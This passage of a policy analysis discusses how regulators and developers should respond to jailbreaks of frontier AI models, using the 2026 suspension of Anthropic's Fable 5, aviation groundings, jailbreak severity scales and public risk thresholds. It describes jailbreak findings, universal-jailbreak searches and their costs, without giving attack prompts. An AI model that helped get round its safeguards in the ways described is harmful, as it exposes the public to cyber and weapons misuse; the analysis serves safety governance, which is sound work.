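In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new instructions for pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December an internal FAA analysis, which a House committee later published, estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing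 did not fix it. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA at first saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the two crashes.

Regulators acted before investigators had established what caused the second crash, because it resembled the first. That supports acting before the severity is known, and so does the failure of the FAA's milder response after the first crash. But by then two crashes had killed 346 people. Nobody had publicly identified any harm from the Fable 5 bypass, so a rule that halts access at that stage would be much stricter than aviation regulators were in 2019. A supporter of the rule could answer that those regulators should have been stricter. The first crash was already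 evidence against Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly.

The comparison fails in other ways. Sensor faults are accidental, and engineers can estimate from flight hours how often they will occur. Misuse of a jailbreak is deliberate and could go from nothing to thousands of attempts after a single post online, so a first week without incidents offers little reassurance. This favours a quick halt. However, a halt may be less effective when close substitutes are available, because someone with a jailbreak may move to a model with weaker safeguards, whereas airlines could move passengers to other aircraft with good safety records.

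Developers can also fix AI models much faster than manufacturers can fix aircraft. The US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months while Boeing revised the software, regulators checked it and pilots retrained. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change a classifier for every user at once. A halt might therefore last only days, which would make it less disruptive, but the developer might also fix the safeguard before a halt does much good.

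### Would the rule stop every release?

Anthropic warned that the government's standard would halt all new deployments. Its reasoning is that if every safeguard has a bypass and every bypass triggers a halt, every model ends up offline.

Supporters of a strict rule can limit it to failures that expose a dangerous capability the developer has declared. The rule would then never apply to most models. For the rest, some supporters would accept the objection's conclusion. They would argue that the public should not have a capability that could do catastrophic harm and that no safeguard can contain, and that the developer can still offer it to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

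Supporters of a halt can also say that it is temporary. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If someone found a qualifying bypass in every 90-day period and each repair took 18 days, the public would lose the model for a fifth of the time. That would be a serious loss for anyone who relied on it, but it would be far from ending all releases.

Sacks wanted to restore access once Anthropic had patched the reported jailbreak. But if one bypass is evidence of others, patching it does not show that the safeguards now work. A consistent strict rule would require new tests of the whole system before the model returned. If passing required perfect safeguards, the model would stay offline permanently. So even if the rule made halting automatic, someone would still have to decide how many remaining weaknesses to accept before restoring access.

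### Reporting and weaker-guarded models

A strict rule could also discourage people from finding and reporting flaws. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found, and within days the model was offline worldwide. A developer that expects the same result may give outsiders less access for testing or search less thoroughly itself. A competitor would have a reason to search for flaws just to get a rival's product withdrawn. It is not known whether the June order deterred anyone from reporting. A law could protect researchers who act in good faith and punish concealment much more heavily than disclosure. That would encourage developers to disclose the flaws they already know about, but they would still have a reason not to search for more.

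Some users will also move to models with weaker safeguards. For ordinary users this is mostly an inconvenience. An attacker who moves to a less capable model loses the abilities that the halt was meant to deny, so the rule still works while the halted model is well ahead. Techzine expected any such lead to be temporary, because other developers, including Chinese ones that let anyone download their models, would eventually match Mythos. After that, a halt in one country would mostly move misuse elsewhere. The Global Call proposes a treaty to stop companies from escaping to laxer countries, but no such treaty exists. A government acting alone therefore has to check, each time it considers a halt, how much more capable the model is than those that would remain available.

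### A rule for mass-casualty capabilities only

A narrower rule would apply only to safeguards against assistance with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for these weapons, because an engineered pathogen can spread long after the developer has repaired the model. A halt would also disrupt the public less than one covering security work. People still found Fable 5 useful when it launched with almost all biology queries blocked, whereas blocking security work takes a tool away from people who repair software.

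The severity of a safeguard failure is harder to check for weapons than for software. A laboratory can run an exploit on a spare computer, but it cannot safely build a weapon to see whether a model's instructions work. Experts would have to judge the text instead, looking for errors that would ruin the whole recipe, which a jailbroken model may make. A firm answer could take weeks, which is a good reason to halt access to the affected function in the meantime. The rule would still need a threshold for how much help counts, or it would apply to models that only repeat what textbooks contain.

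This version would not have taken Fable 5 offline in June, because the Amazon finding concerned software flaws. Whoever drafts it would have to decide whether to include cyberattacks that could kill many people, such as by shutting down hospitals or a power grid. If they did, Sacks's argument would apply again, but officials would have to show that the bypass gave access to capabilities for such attacks.

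## The case for tolerating narrow failures and grading the response

Any rule for halting access needs a way to tell a critical failure from a trivial one. Many people who work in computer security treat this as the main task, as do Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023). They expect every safeguard to fail somewhere, so they want to rank the failures and keep drastic measures for the worst. On this view, a narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little help calls for a repair, as a minor flaw in a web browser calls for an update.

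There is good evidence that failures will keep coming. 0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tried techniques it already knew on successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. A rule that withdrew a model for any working jailbreak would have applied to Fable 5 on the day it came out. But 0DIN's count doesn't show how much an attacker could have done with those 11 techniques.

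The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* goes further and calls jailbreaks a permanent feature of AI systems. It cites a proof published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal mathematical systems, to AI guardrails. According to the newsletter, he showed that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A regulator can't tell from this proof how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, or how much harm the answer would do.

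If every jailbreak could lead to a catastrophe, the certainty of jailbreaks would be a reason not to release the model. Supporters of grading therefore also have to show that most failures are minor and that someone can identify the serious ones in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that more limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous, so looking only for universal ones would miss some serious failures.

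Developers already grade their models in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers add safeguards once a model is capable enough that it could enable serious harm without them. Rating jailbreaks applies the same approach to failures of those safeguards.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned. The scale covers only cybersecurity. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing were also working on it. Through that project, Anthropic gives selected organisations its Mythos models for defensive work.

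A rater first scores capability gain from 0 to 4, compared with what scanners, public exploit collections and other AI models already offer. A 4 means the output matches an expert's work or makes experts much faster, and that misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could tell which parts work, because the attacker then needs that expertise. If the gain is 0, the rater stops and records the finding as CJS-0 (informational), however easy or well known the technique is.

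If there is some gain, the rater scores breadth, the number of different targets or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets a 0 for breadth, but the rater continues scoring it.

Ease of weaponisation measures how much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak technique into a working attack. The score is high if a single prompt works on the first or second try, and low if the attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries. Anthropic distinguishes this from capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could be awkward to use and still add a great deal to an expert hacker's capabilities.

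Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the top score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets 0 if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted tester is keeping it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate score for techniques that testers would find with standard effort.

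The rater then adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five bands, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. According to Mitchell, Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Its example of CJS-0 is a simple database attack that common tutorials already teach.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it, which is a reason to add points across axes. If each extra point, on any axis, makes a jailbreak three times as serious, then two extra points make it nine times as serious, so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. But no number of points can represent multiplying by zero, so a jailbreak with no capability gain needs a separate rule.

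Because the scores are added, a weak technique that everyone knows can get the same total as a powerful one that only a few specialists know. Anthropic partly corrects for this by treating the calculated level as a minimum, which the rater can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single grave output, a safeguard that the developer can't repair quickly, and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

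This rule stops a developer from arguing for a milder result after scoring. But a developer that does its own rating can still choose a low score for capability gain at the start, and a 0 there ends the process.

### Two worked examples

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show how the comparison with other tools works. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to log their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Its disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to repair systems.

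Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into many of the world's servers before defenders knew about the flaw. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw in an old copy of Log4j today, the capability gain is 0 and the rater stops at CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else had improved.

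Log4Shell still scores 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, because an unrepaired server is as easy to break into as ever. CJS rates what the jailbreak adds, so its score can change while the CVSS score stays the same.

Testing a jailbreak on old or planted flaws, as Amazon's researchers did, is safer than looking for new flaws in software that people rely on. But if the tests reveal only flaws that any scanner can find, the jailbreak scores 0, even if it might do more on harder targets.

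The rating of the Amazon finding depends heavily on capability gain. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the results. If so, the gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. A critic could assume some gain, perhaps because Fable 5 finds flaws more reliably than Haiku 4.5, or because the technique would also have worked on harder code. The table compares Anthropic's version with a critic's, which scores the gain at 1 out of 4.

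| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the critic's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, so the rating stops | 1 |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, because the technique worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Moderate, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Anywhere from 0 to full marks |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or higher |

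Under the critic's assumption, most of the points could come from axes other than capability gain. Discoverability is especially hard to score. Amazon reported the finding in confidence, which suggests a score of 0. But its researchers had found the technique within days, and by the time the model returned, Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* had publicly described its gist. The critic could hardly have raised the level for lack of a quick fix, because Anthropic had a classifier for the reported technique in less than three weeks.

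A shared scale would have focused the 12 June argument on whether other available models could do the same thing, which a laboratory can test, though it would not have ended the argument. It would have been less useful to officials worried about the next bypass, because a rater can score only the techniques that someone has reported.

### The Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework covers only cybersecurity, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" to it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime.

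A rater gives four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up the severity of the jailbreak, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The rater adds severity and likelihood to reach a final rating between low and critical. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each score:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
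| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The most important difference from Anthropic's scale is how much weight capability gain carries. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 each for scope, deployment and discovery, for a total of 10 out of 12. Another scores 3 for gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, for a total of 5. Simple addition ranks the first, a well-known trick that barely helps anyone, far above the second, which gives a few skilled attackers nearly the full power of the model.

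The Forum avoids this by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A low gain should therefore keep the rating low even if the technique is well known, and a high gain should keep it high even if the technique is hard to find. On Anthropic's scale, capability gain limits the level only when it is 0, and above that it is just one of four numbers added together. The rater can raise the level when the sum is too low for a dangerous jailbreak, but can't lower it when the sum is too high for a trivial one.

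The scales also differ on secrecy. Anthropic allows a 0 for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps the technique confidential, whereas the Forum's 0 depends on how much money, access or equipment an attacker would need to find it. The Forum's approach seems safer for techniques that take few resources to find, because someone else could soon discover them.

Two unrelated kinds of attack are enough to earn the top score for scope on the Forum's scale, so that score doesn't mean a jailbreak is universal. The AI security nonprofit FAR.AI uses a much stricter standard. In its tests, a jailbreak counts as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

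Both scales improve on an earlier one that left capability gain out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula for a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30F)

V is the share of AI companies that the technique affects, M is the share of models, S is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and F is how well the output fulfils the request. A technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. But a technique could score close to 10 if it made every model produce blocked information that is also available in any library.

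The Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso welcomed Anthropic's draft severity framework because many research papers don't show what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak. He wrote in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) that these papers test jailbreaks only against lists of blocked prompts. Anthropic also invited researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Grading could encourage such reports, because a researcher who finds a minor jailbreak has less reason to fear that reporting it will take the model offline.

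### What software security learned from its own scores

CVSS, on which Anthropic modelled its scale, has been in use since 2005. It gave software companies, their customers and regulators a common way to describe how bad a flaw is. Many organisations then began repairing flaws in order of their severity score. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery that found this works no better than choosing flaws at random. One reason is that attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and many severe ones are in programs that few people use or that outsiders can't reach.

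The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. It draws on more than 1,400 features of each flaw and on data about real attacks. Suppose a company has one flaw with a CVSS severity score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, and another with a score of 7.5 and a 40% chance. If it ranked them by severity alone, it would repair the 9.8 flaw first, even though the other is 400 times as likely to be exploited. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can get the same risk coverage with an eighth of the repair work.

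EPSS doesn't account for what a particular organisation stands to lose. The same flaw matters more on a hospital's patient database than on a spare test machine. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) includes this context. A security team answers questions such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much damage it would do. The result is a decision instead of a number, such as to keep watching the flaw or to repair it at once.

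The US government has moved in the same direction. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now bases federal agencies' repair deadlines on SSVC instead of CVSS. According to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the change dates from 11 June 2026, the day before the order against Fable 5.

The jailbreak scales try to capture likelihood by rating ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which are judgements about what attackers could do. CVSS also rates how easy a flaw is to exploit, and it still predicts real attacks poorly. A jailbreak version of EPSS would need records of actual attacks. Developers hold most of those records because they see the traffic to their own models, but nobody has a complete record for a model that people download and run themselves.

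Neither jailbreak scale includes a score for where the model is deployed. The same bypass may produce only embarrassing text from a customer service chatbot, but could shut a company down if it works on an agent that can change the company's servers. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft says people should judge an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust for deployment themselves, and warns that most never did so with CVSS.

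This weakens the case for tying a fixed response to each level. A CJS-2 jailbreak that criminals are using against hospitals may be more urgent than a CJS-3 jailbreak that one tester has reported in confidence. A regulator can use the levels to decide which findings to look at first, but to choose a measure it also needs evidence of exploitation and needs to know where people use the model.

### When the baseline moves

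Both scales measure capability gain over a baseline that rises as other tools improve. This relative measure suits a regulator deciding whether to restrict one model, but it can make jailbreaks look less serious even as the world becomes more dangerous.

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows how quickly the baseline can move. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic tested models on writing working exploits for the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has long argued for tighter regulation, but it cites a similar conclusion from the US government's CAISI. Anthropic also found that users could get around or remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

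Suppose someone had found a jailbreak in June that gave the public Mythos's full ability to write exploits. A rater would have given it a high score for capability gain. After the release of GLM-5.3, the same jailbreak would get a much lower score, although nobody would be any safer. The score might not fall to 0, because running GLM-5.3 without its guardrails takes a lot of computing power, which an attacker wouldn't have to supply if they jailbroke a model on its developer's servers.

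Small gains for attackers can also add up without any single jailbreak getting a serious rating. Suppose attackers using existing tools succeed against a type of network 10% of the time, and raters treat an improvement of up to two percentage points as no gain. A jailbreak of a new model raises the success rate to 12% and is rated CJS-0. The jailbroken model then becomes part of the baseline, so the next jailbreak can raise the rate to 14% and still get a CJS-0. After ten such releases, attackers succeed 30% of the time, even though every jailbreak was rated CJS-0.

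Rival developers can also use each other's models as an excuse. If two models can produce the same exploit after a jailbreak, each developer can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because the other model is available. Restricting either alone would achieve little, but restricting both might achieve a lot. A developer can even point to its own earlier products. Two of the models Anthropic used for comparison in June, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, were its own.

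The developers with the weakest safeguards have the most influence on the baseline. In July FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $58 each for Grok and $278 each for Gemini. It found none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, despite spending more than $14,200 on the search. If a rater counts everything a jailbroken Grok can do as already available, xAI's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks at every other company.

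Raters would do better to publish two scores than to leave poorly guarded models out of the baseline. Leaving them out would stop careless developers from lowering the bar for the rest, but the score would overstate what a restriction could achieve, because attackers could still use those models. The first score would compare the jailbreak with today's tools, to show whether restricting this model would help. The second would compare it with the tools available on a fixed date, to show how far attackers' abilities have risen overall. If the first score were low and the second high, acting against a single developer would achieve little, and the regulator should look at the whole market.

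### The objection that developers wrote the scales

Developers benefit from scales that make their own failures look small. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon finding was minor at most, but accused Anthropic of trying to set the rules for the whole industry. According to Resilient Cyber, a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, just as software severity ratings would if software makers rated their own flaws. The Forum's framework has the same problem because the Forum's members are also developers.

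Supporters can reply that developers know most about how jailbreaks work, and that people outside the industry can read and comment on both drafts. Amazon also helped write Anthropic's scale after reporting the bypass that took Anthropic's models offline, so not all of Anthropic's advisers were friendly. However, Amazon is an investor in Anthropic.

The drafts give mixed evidence of bias. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level and the reasons for raising one work against developers. The moving baseline favours them, and Anthropic's emphasis on whether a jailbreak helps experts and not only novices might too. A technique that let thousands of beginners do what a few hundred experts already can might get a modest score, although it could greatly increase the number of attacks. A regulator responsible for protecting small businesses might well have weighted this differently.

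The newsletter Resilient Cyber would give the scale to an independent body, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI or OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks and other faults, such as corrupted training data. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased towards it. Other founding members come from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, as well as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Developers would therefore still be involved if OWASP took over the scale, but they would no longer have the final say.

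Housing the scale at an independent organization would also help if it prevented rival scales from multiplying, because a developer with several to choose from could quote whichever gave the lowest rating.

Who does the scoring matters even more. Even a neutral scale would have produced a CJS-0 in June if Anthropic had supplied the only comparison with other models. If a public laboratory did the scoring and published its evidence for each axis, critics could challenge a particular score instead of having to trust or distrust the developer's conclusion.

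## The case for public authorities setting the acceptable risk in advance

A regulator can't determine how much risk to accept from a severity score alone, even one from an independent laboratory. In June 2026 Anthropic judged the residual risk low enough to keep Fable 5 online, and within about a day officials judged it too high. Some critics of both Anthropic and the officials accept that a useful model will always carry some risk, but they want a public authority to set the acceptable level before release and publish that level.

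Supporters of this approach don't trust developers to choose the acceptable risk because a company earns money from a release while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. They want the limit set in advance because officials in a crisis have only hours to decide and little evidence. An advance limit would also leave less room for favouritism, as would a firm rule for halting access, and a developer could check its model against the limit before spending money on a launch.

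Both advocacy groups and developers support the principle. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the US Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also leaves decisions about frontier risks to representative government, not to companies acting alone. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, accepts in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that the trade-off between risk and benefit needs public discussion. Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk is harder, but regulators in other fields have done it.

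### Risk limits in Britain and the United States

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published its tolerability-of-risk scheme in 1988. A public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B, had recommended that the HSE state openly what level of risk it considered tolerable. The HSE later extended the scheme to other industries.

The scheme has three bands. If a risk is unacceptable, the operator must reduce it or stop, almost regardless of the benefits. Below that, a risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. People put up with such a risk to get a benefit and expect someone to keep it under review. The lowest risks are broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually ask for further reductions.

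The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and defined them relative to the risks that people already run. For someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

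| Risk | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Britain: death of a worker, upper limit of tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 |
| Britain: death of a member of the public, upper limit of tolerable risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Britain: death of either, broadly acceptable below this level | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Britain: one accident at a major site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| US: prompt death of a plant's neighbour in a reactor accident | about 1 in 2,000,000 |
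| US: death of a plant's neighbour from cancer that the plant caused | about 1 in 500,000 |

Both regulators use these figures to judge when to demand more from an operator, rather than applying them mechanically. The HSE describes its figures as guidelines, and the NRC does not make each reactor prove that it meets the goals.

The British figure for accidents that kill 50 or more people is the easiest to adapt to AI. Engineers can estimate the risk to a nuclear plant's neighbours, but a jailbroken model could help someone attack people anywhere. Anthropic uses the same number in a bill it drafted for Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if harm was foreseeable in the near term and could exceed either $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The law firm's summary gives no probability.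 One judge might consider a 1% chance foreseeable, while another might require 30%. The British limit avoids this problem because it also states how often such an accident may happen.

### What "reasonably practicable" would ask of a classifier

British employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts' reading of that phrase dates from a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

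This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Suppose misuse that gets past a classifier causes an expected $40 million of harm a year. A tighter setting would reduce this to $25 million but cost $30 million in lost sales and wasted work. The cost is twice the $15 million benefit, so an ordinary comparison would reject the change. The HSE has no fixed multiplier for gross disproportion, but people have discussed figures between two and ten since the Sizewell inquiry. If the multiplier were ten, the developer would have to tighten the classifier. If the next tightening cost $60 million and removed only $1 million of expected harm, the developer could stop there.

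The duty to take precautions grows as they become less burdensome. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers, for example, needs far less extra computation than its first. A developer might have had a good argument against running the first generation on every model it sold, but that argument would be harder to make for the second.

A tighter classifier can also create risk. If it stops a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw, an intruder may find the flaw first. The developer would have to subtract that added risk from the risk the classifier removes, and beyond some point tightening would make people less safe.

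If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the classifier the company added before Fable 5 returned removed very little risk and blocked more harmless coding work, so this test might not have required it.

British inspectors are reluctant to let an operator remove an existing precaution merely to save a lot of money. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August to block fewer requests, a regulator with the same attitude would have asked the company to show that the new safeguards stopped dangerous requests about as well as the old ones.

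All of this applies only in the tolerable band. If the risk is above the upper limit, a developer can't keep the model on sale by showing that better safeguards would be too expensive.

### Who decides what is acceptable now

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define its own measurable tiers of risk in advance, based mainly on what its models can do, and explain how it will use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

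The developer must then apply those criteria with a safety margin, which in the Code means an allowance for error, not the band of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. The margin must account for model abilities that tests missed and for users who get around the safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting the model or withdrawing it.

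The Code requires developers to plan for safeguards sometimes failing, but each developer still chooses its own level of acceptable risk. The European Commission's AI Office can question that choice, but the Code sets no figure to compare it with.

Developers' frameworks mostly describe the acceptable level of risk in words. The Frontier Model Forum says these frameworks usually set one threshold for when a capability could enable extreme harm and another for when safeguards have made the model acceptable to deploy. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for developers to adapt. It defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk "would be unacceptable, without adequate safety and security measures". A developer that adopted this definition would still have to decide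 what "unacceptable" and "adequate" mean.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI set a more exact limit in its framework, which allowed release only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. Anyone with the questions can check the answer rate, but it doesn't measure how much harm follows. The risk also depends on who gets the answers and what they can do with them.

A developer can also change its own limit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had noted that a fixed standard could hold a developer back if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

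The amount of risk that Anthropic will accept now depends partly on what its competitors do. There is a serious argument for this change, because one company's pause may achieve little if a less careful rival takes the lead. A government can remove some of the competitive pressure by applying one limit to every developer in its market. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that set mandatory safety thresholds. It also reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So the company still sometimes slows down voluntarily, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

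The US government tests models before release, but it hasn't said what it considers acceptable. It finished a voluntary testing framework by early August and kept it confidential, so it is unclear what standards developers have to meet, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software. She wants the government to publish similar thresholds for AI. Developers would then know when to expect a review, but not how much risk they could leave in place.

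Several proposals in Congress also leave the level open:

- The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).
- A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that release would generally depend on adopting the agency's recommendations. Unless regulations fixed a level, the agency would be choosing one for each model.
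- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework comes closest to a public limit. It would have the standards agency NIST write measurable, risk-based standards, and an independent auditor would check each model against them before release, as Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) explains.

Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, which may help such proposals. But President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and resists anything that might slow it down, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

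### The framework of November 2026

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), circulated in Washington in November. It names no author or organisation, and its authorship remains unconfirmed. It claims to draw on "decades of national security expertise" without saying whose. It is separate from the framework Cantwell released on 7 October.

Under an anonymous proposal, the government would sort AI models into hazard levels and specify safeguards for each. The idea comes from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels together and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would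 test them against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the leading developers would check the safeguards while the companies built their models.

The proposal takes the choice away from both the developer and the official in a crisis, and it does not require estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But it contains no numerical risk limits, and it may need them. If a biosafety level requires an airlock, an inspector can see whether the laboratory has one. An AI hazard level could require a classifier, but checking that it is there would not be enough, because every classifier lets some dangerous requests through. The agencies would have to set a limit on how many, which requires some idea of how much harm the public should accept.

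### From a risk limit to a capability limit

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) explains how a limit on harm could lead to rules a developer can apply. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. A capability threshold instead describes something the model can do, such as writing exploits for well-defended systems.

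The three researchers consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to prevent. But risk is much harder to estimate reliably than capability. They therefore recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the latter. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, because regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set them.

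Nuclear regulators do something similar. Nobody can observe a 1-in-2,000,000 risk to a plant's neighbour, so the NRC's staff use a stand-in that engineers can analyse, a limit of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

Suppose an authority decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Its analysts think that ten groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. The limit would then allow a model without safeguards to raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. The authority's experts would work out which test results indicate that much help, and those results would set the capability threshold.

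By the same sum, if a more capable model would raise each group's chance by a full percentage point, its safeguards could let only one group in a hundred get past them. A universal jailbreak that any of the ten groups could use would put the model far over the limit, while a narrow one that gave no useful help with such an attack would leave the total unchanged.

### Rare catastrophes and unreliable numbers

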